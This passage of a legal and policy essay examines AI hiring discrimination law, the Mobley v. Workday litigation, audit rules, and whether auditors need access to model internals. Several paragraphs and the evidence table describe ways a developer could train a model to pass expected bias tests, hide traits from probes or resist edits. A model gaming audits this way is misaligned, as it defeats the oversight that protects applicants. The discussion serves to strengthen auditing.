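Suppose an employer removes names from resumes, but a model infers each applicant's race from their college and lowers some scores as a result. A protected trait has then affected the decision even though nobody gave it to the model.

Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, argue that disparate treatment law does little about discrimination that a model learns without anyone intending it. On this view, such cases belong under disparate impact law, which lets the employer try to justify the model. A defendant could also argue that an inference inside a model isn't the employer's own classification of anyone. Most large models encode race in some form, so treating encoding as a violation would make most of them unlawful.

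In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth take a broader view of the equivalent UK rule, arguing that some automated decisions are direct discrimination, which UK law generally doesn't allow a defendant to justify. Direct discrimination in the UK doesn't require a hostile motive, so a system can directly discriminate if it relies on a criterion inseparable from a protected trait. The argument doesn't fully apply in the United States, where disparate treatment usually requires intent.

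Internal evidence would matter most in a case like this, because a paired test that changed the college could not distinguish a response to race from a response to prestige. A plaintiff could cite an experiment like Karvonen and Marks's, in which editing the model's internal race and gender directions shrank the gap between colleges, though a defendant could reply that those directions also encoded information other than race and gender.

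One plaintiff in a lawsuit against the software company Workday makes a similar argument about health, alleging that hiring algorithms can infer illness from signs such as medical leave and reject people on that basis. The judge let the claim continue in June 2026, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood. But the judge decided only that the plaintiff had permission to add these allegations, not that they were true.

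### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In 2024 the federal government treated disparate impact as a way to police AI. The Justice Department and other agencies declared in their *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that existing laws covered automated systems. They cited EEOC guidance on how hiring algorithms could have a disparate impact.

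That policy has since been reversed. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the guidance was deleted and that President Trump signed an order in April 2025 telling the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate-impact theory. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that the EEOC has stopped its disparate-impact investigations.

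The Office of Legal Counsel went further on June 9, 2026, concluding that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. Its main objection is that disparate-impact liability pressures employers to make decisions based on race. The opinion's central example is the city of New Haven, which discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam because White firefighters had done better and it feared a lawsuit. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself illegal discrimination.

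The opinion would make all three steps harder for workers:

| Step | Title VII | The Office of Legal Counsel's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A particular practice causes a disparate impact | The worker has to show that the practice itself caused the gap, not outside factors or the employer's other practices |
| Justification | The practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | The practice only has to be a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose, and selection tests presumably qualify |
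| Alternative | The employer refuses an equally effective practice with less impact | The alternative has to work just as well, including on cost |

Under this reading, an employer might defend a screening model without a study showing that its scores predict performance. Evidence that the model caused the gap would matter more, and so would a working alternative to the model. An outside auditor who has only hiring totals could not provide either.

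The opinion also treats even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. A developer who tried to reduce bias by adjusting a model until its selection rates matched across racial groups could therefore face a disparate-treatment claim. Editing a model so that race no longer affects its scores has a different aim and would arguably be easier to defend, particularly if the developer didn't choose the edit to reach a target rate.

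Former leaders of the EEOC and other agencies dispute the opinion. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they argue that the Supreme Court has long treated the two kinds of discrimination law as compatible. They also object that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. Burrows argues that Title VII gives employers a reason to check that an AI tool measures what the job requires, because the law forbids only unjustified impacts.

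The opinion is not a court ruling, and Epstein Becker Green notes that it binds only the EEOC. Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII and state law, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out.

The retreat may also reduce the evidence available. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the EEO-1 report, in which larger private employers count their workers by race, sex and job category. It also plans to withdraw its part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the 1978 document that contains the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. In its agenda, the EEOC projected a final decision in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review.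 The OPM, which manages the federal government's workforce, has already removed references to the guidelines from its personnel rules.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known US lawsuit over AI hiring shows how hard evidence can be to obtain. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, says Workday's software discriminated against him when he applied for 80 to 100 jobs. ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'* reports that Workday denies this and that the judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The disparate-impact claims continued.

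In May 2025 the judge allowed Mobley to notify other applicants over 40, who could then join the age claim. Mealey's *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026) describes a March 2026 ruling that again let disparate-impact claims go forward. Workday then sought an immediate appeal on whether applicants can bring such claims under federal age discrimination law. The judge denied the request on July 6, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. By then, the court had not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

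A ruling on May 29, 2026 determined what evidence the plaintiffs could get from Workday. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, explain, the plaintiffs had asked for three important sets of records:

| Records requested | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Workday's own bias-testing data | Denied | Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice |
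| Data on people who applied to Workday's customers | Denied | Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand |
| Workday's EEO-1 reports and related federal records | Granted | Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff, so the records could show what it knew about disparities |

The second ruling concerns the data the plaintiffs need most, because calculating a selection rate requires applicant records. Some of Workday's customers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for those records. The third ruling gives the plaintiffs much less, because EEO-1 reports describe a company's employees, not the applicants its software rejected. The EEOC has proposed ending these reports.

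The first ruling affects anyone who hopes to rely on a developer's own tests. Workday had mentioned its bias testing in a public fact sheet, but the judge held that this did not waive its right to keep the data private, partly because Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct such testing so that it stays confidential. A law requiring companies to submit their test results would make a claim like Workday's harder to defend.

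The lawsuit may also make state law more important. In June 2026 the judge let claims under California's civil rights law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools in California. Maatman and colleagues conclude that a company in California could be liable under that law even to applicants who live and seek work in other states.

### What local, state and EU rules ask for

New York City's Local Law 144 requires outcome data. An employer may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and divides each rate by the highest one. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares how often each group scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could show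 little difference between groups on that comparison and still interview one group at a much higher rate than another.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, subject to other discrimination laws. It also doesn't require evidence that the tool predicts performance. Another weakness is that combining data from several employers can hide gaps in individual jobs, as Bommasani and colleagues noted.

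Few employers have published audits. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The others may not have broken the law, because employers have wide discretion over whether it covers their tools. Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

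California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, apply existing discrimination law to automated systems. They require employers to keep data from these systems for four years, which preserves the records needed to calculate selection rates. They also make bias testing relevant in a lawsuit, including how recent and thorough the tests were, their results and how the employer responded. They don't require any particular kind of test. An employer that cites good results in its defense may struggle to keep the underlying data confidential, as Workday has found. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reports that state lawmakers are considering further testing and transparency requirements.

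Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. The original version required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which it defined to include unequal treatment and unequal impact. It also required users to assess each system every year. Lawmakers postponed the law's start date from February to June 2026 and have since changed its content.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to giving regulators access to a model itself. As adopted in 2024, it classifies hiring software as high-risk and requires developers to examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. Under strict conditions, they may use sensitive information such as ethnicity to do this. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for hiring systems.

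The Act gives national authorities access in stages. They can inspect a high-risk system's documentation and its training and test data, remotely if appropriate. They can demand the source code only if other tests have proved insufficient and they need it to check compliance. The Act's rules for outside assessors mention access to a trained model's parameters, but most hiring software doesn't need an outside assessment because the developer can certify it. For general-purpose models, the Commission can request access through an API (a channel through which software queries the model) or other technical means, including source code.

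### Is permission to query a model enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need to examine the inside of a system as well as query it. An auditor who can only send queries has to guess which inputs will reveal a problem, and cannot study parts of the system separately or reliably establish why it failed. Access to the weights and activations lets an auditor search for failures more efficiently and test explanations by changing the model. The paper also calls for access to information outside the model, such as training data, documentation and details of how people use the system.

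Cyberey and colleagues build on this argument, adding that a developer who knows which tests to expect can train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying bias. For example, a model could learn to ignore the names on resumes but still respond to the colleges listed.

The audits of real systems support the call for information about how developers built the systems more strongly than the call for activations. Auditors used patients' records to find that the health algorithm had the wrong target, and they found Rotterdam's unused bias test in the source code. Cyberey and colleagues could also have reached their credit result without activations, but without steering, a regulator might have stopped after the first output test.

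Developers may refuse deeper access because weights can be a company's most valuable trade secret, and anyone who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. Casper and colleagues respond that auditors could work on the developer's premises or through an interface that lets them run approved analyses without downloading the model. Contracts could impose penalties for leaks. These measures reduce the risk but leave the auditor more dependent on the developer, who controls the equipment and may learn what the auditor is looking for.

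Another objection to steering is its cost. It requires specialists who can choose suitable texts and layers, and it requires controls to check that the edit did not disturb something else. The specialists may have to repeat the work whenever the developer changes the model. A regulator could run many paired tests for the same money, although it would also have to repeat them after an update.

Even with unrestricted access, regulators would lack agreed thresholds. The last step in Cyberey and colleagues' procedure checks whether a model's sensitivity falls below a "negligible threshold", but the law doesn't define one. The four-fifths rule is crude, but it uses selection rates, which measure what happened to applicants. The slope from a steering test depends on the texts used to set its scale, so two auditors could correctly calculate slopes of 2 and 5 points for the same model.

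### How the kinds of evidence compare

| Evidence | Legal question it fits best | Repeatability | Main sources of error | Access needed | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome records | Did the practice cause a disparate impact? | High, if auditors use the same jobs, groups and cutoff | Small samples; applicants who differ in qualifications | Records of applicants and decisions, with group labels | Combine jobs or choose a favorable cutoff |
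| Paired tests | Did a protected trait change the decision? | High with the same model, settings and prompt; lower across prompts | Names that suggest class or age; proxies left unchanged | Queries to the system, with the employer's real prompt | Train the model to pass expected tests |
| Probes | Neither claim directly; could the model have used the trait? | Varies with the layer, texts and type of probe | Information that the model encodes but ignores | Activations | Hide the trait from standard probes |
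| Interventions | Did the model's internal version of the trait affect the decision? | Varies with the texts, layer and strength | Directions that include other concepts; unrealistic activations | Permission to alter activations | Train the model to resist expected edits |

When US federal judges decide whether to admit expert evidence, they consider whether others can test the method, whether it has a known error rate, and whether specialists accept it. Outcome records and paired tests use standard statistics that courts have dealt with for decades. Internal methods would face more questions. If two race vectors gave very different results for the same model, as Cyberey and colleagues' did, an opposing lawyer would ask which one was right.

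Error rates for internal tools come mostly from experiments in which researchers planted a behavior in the model. If few models are biased, most of a fairly accurate tool's flags could be wrong. Suppose 10 out of 100 models are biased, and a tool flags 80% of biased models and 20% of unbiased ones. It would flag 8 biased models and 18 unbiased ones, so fewer than a third of its flags would be correct.

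That would be poor evidence in court, but it could help an agency decide which models to investigate. The agency would find 8 of the 10 biased models by investigating the 26 flagged ones, with about a quarter of the work of investigating all 100. It could then run paired tests on the flagged models and request the employers' records. It would miss two biased models, so the lack of a flag would not be good evidence that a model was fair.
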